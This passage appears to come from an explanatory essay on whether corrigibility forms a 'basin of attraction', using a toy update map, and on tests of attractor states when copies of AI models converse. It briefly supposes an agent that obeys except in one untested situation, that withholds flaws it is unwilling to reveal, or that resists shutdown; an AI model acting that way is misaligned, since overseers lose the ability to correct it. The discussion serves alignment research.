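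The state here is the agent's goals and habits, and the update map is one round of revision by the agent and its overseer. Nobody has written this map down, but a one-number version shows what the claim requires. Let x be the degree of corrigibility, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and suppose each revision follows the earlier rule x²(3 − 2x). Repeated revision then moves an agent that starts at 0.6 toward 1 and one that starts at 0.4 toward 0. Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect attraction near 1, but it doesn't establish where the basin's border lies, so we can't tell from it whether the basin is broad.

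A real agent has many traits, and revision may not correct the flaws in all of them. A flaw that neither the agent nor the overseer notices has an eigenvalue of 1, meaning that each revision leaves it unchanged, so such flaws can accumulate. For example, an agent might resolve to obey except in one situation that never comes up in testing. A mostly corrigible agent may look for its own flaws and report them, but it can report only those it recognizes and is willing to reveal.

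One defence of the claim compares a corrigible agent to a space probe that engineers can reprogram by radio. They can fix almost anything about the probe, but one bad update can stop it from responding to their signals. Similarly, a single large mistake can push an agent out of even a broad basin.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* points out that people mean different things by corrigibility. In the original version, a corrigible agent lets engineers improve its other properties by trial and error. There may be a basin around those properties, but not "around corrigibility itself". In Christiano's version, the agent seeks its overseer's approval for each action, and corrigibility follows from that. Max Harms proposes making corrigibility the agent's only goal, because any other goal could give it a reason to resist shutdown. These designs have different update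 maps, so evidence of a basin for one would not establish a basin for the others.

### Which predictions people have tested

The argument for the looser usage is that it still lets researchers predict where a system will end up, even if nobody can write down the update map. For a given model, such predictions have been fairly accurate. Other people had posted conversations online that were full of prophecies about the end of the world. Bowman wrote prompts intended to produce conversations like these, but he got almost none, and the bliss state kept appearing instead. When Ko and Geiping repeated some of the debates with three random seeds, their models ended in comparable regions. The models also still separated when both sides had neutral roles.

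*models have some pretty funny attractor states* tried to keep GPT-5.2 away from its usual end state, in which two copies design ever more elaborate systems and procedures. Starting the conversation on rock climbing helped only briefly, and the copies ended up repeating a sentence about climbing grades. A prompt that banned frameworks, code and structured plans worked at first, but by turn 22 the copies were building a decision procedure. In three runs that combined the ban with the climbing topic, the conversation stayed on climbing.

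Predictions about other models have done worse. A prediction that later Claude models would reach the bliss state would have been wrong from the 4.5 generation onwards. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* also found no consistent end state in the final versions of OLMo 3. At one fine-tuning checkpoint, every run had locked into an exact two-step cycle, but the next stage of training made the conversations varied again.

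Arguments about alignment often depend on a stronger prediction, that a system will recover after something disturbs it. Kaplanski tested this for loops of text, but it remains almost untested for corrigibility. According to Wilbin's summary of an interview with Harms, there have been "no benchmarks, no training runs, no papers" on whether Harms's proposal works in practice.
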